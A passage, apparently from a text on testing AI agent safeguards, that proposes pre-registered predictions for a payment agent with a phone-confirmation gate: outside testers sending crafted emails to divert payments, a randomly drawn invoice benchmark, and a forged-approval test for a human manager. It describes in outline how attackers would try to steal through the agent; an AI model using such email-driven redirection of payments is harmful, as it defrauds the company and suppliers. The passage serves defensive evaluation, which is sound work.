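The payment agent is simple enough for its designer to be more specific. Suppose she has added the 30-day limit and a rule that the clerk must phone a supplier before changing an account number. Before anyone writes the code, she could publish these predictions:

1. Outside testers who have the full design, can send any email and have two weeks to try will not get money into an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed by phone. The same testers will succeed against a copy of the agent without the gate.
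2. On 1,000 genuine invoices drawn at random from last year's, the agent with the gate will pay at least 95% as many correctly and on time as the agent without it.
3. A manager who handles 40 approval requests a day for a month, about 800 in total, will approve no more than 4 of 40 forged requests mixed in with the rest.

A single payment to a fraudster refutes the first prediction. The prediction also fails if attackers can't steal from the copy without the gate, because the gate would then have made no visible difference. The test has to include the real clerk, since an attacker who can't get past the gate will target him next.

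The random draw matters for the second prediction because the designer, if she chose the invoices herself, might leave out the half-delivered orders and the suppliers who had just changed banks. The result would also count against her if the 30-day limit sent so many payments to the manager that honest suppliers were paid late.

The figures in the third prediction make it a severe test. If the manager is careful and approves only one forged request in 20, he has about a 95% chance of approving no more than 4 out of 40. If he is careless and approves one in four, that chance is about 2%. A pass would be good evidence that he reads what he approves, at least at 40 requests a day.

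The company might prefer stricter numbers, but it should choose them before it sees any results. The first two tests need a prototype, but the third needs only a mock-up of the approval screen. The company could run that test next month and find out whether its most expensive safeguard works before paying for the rest.
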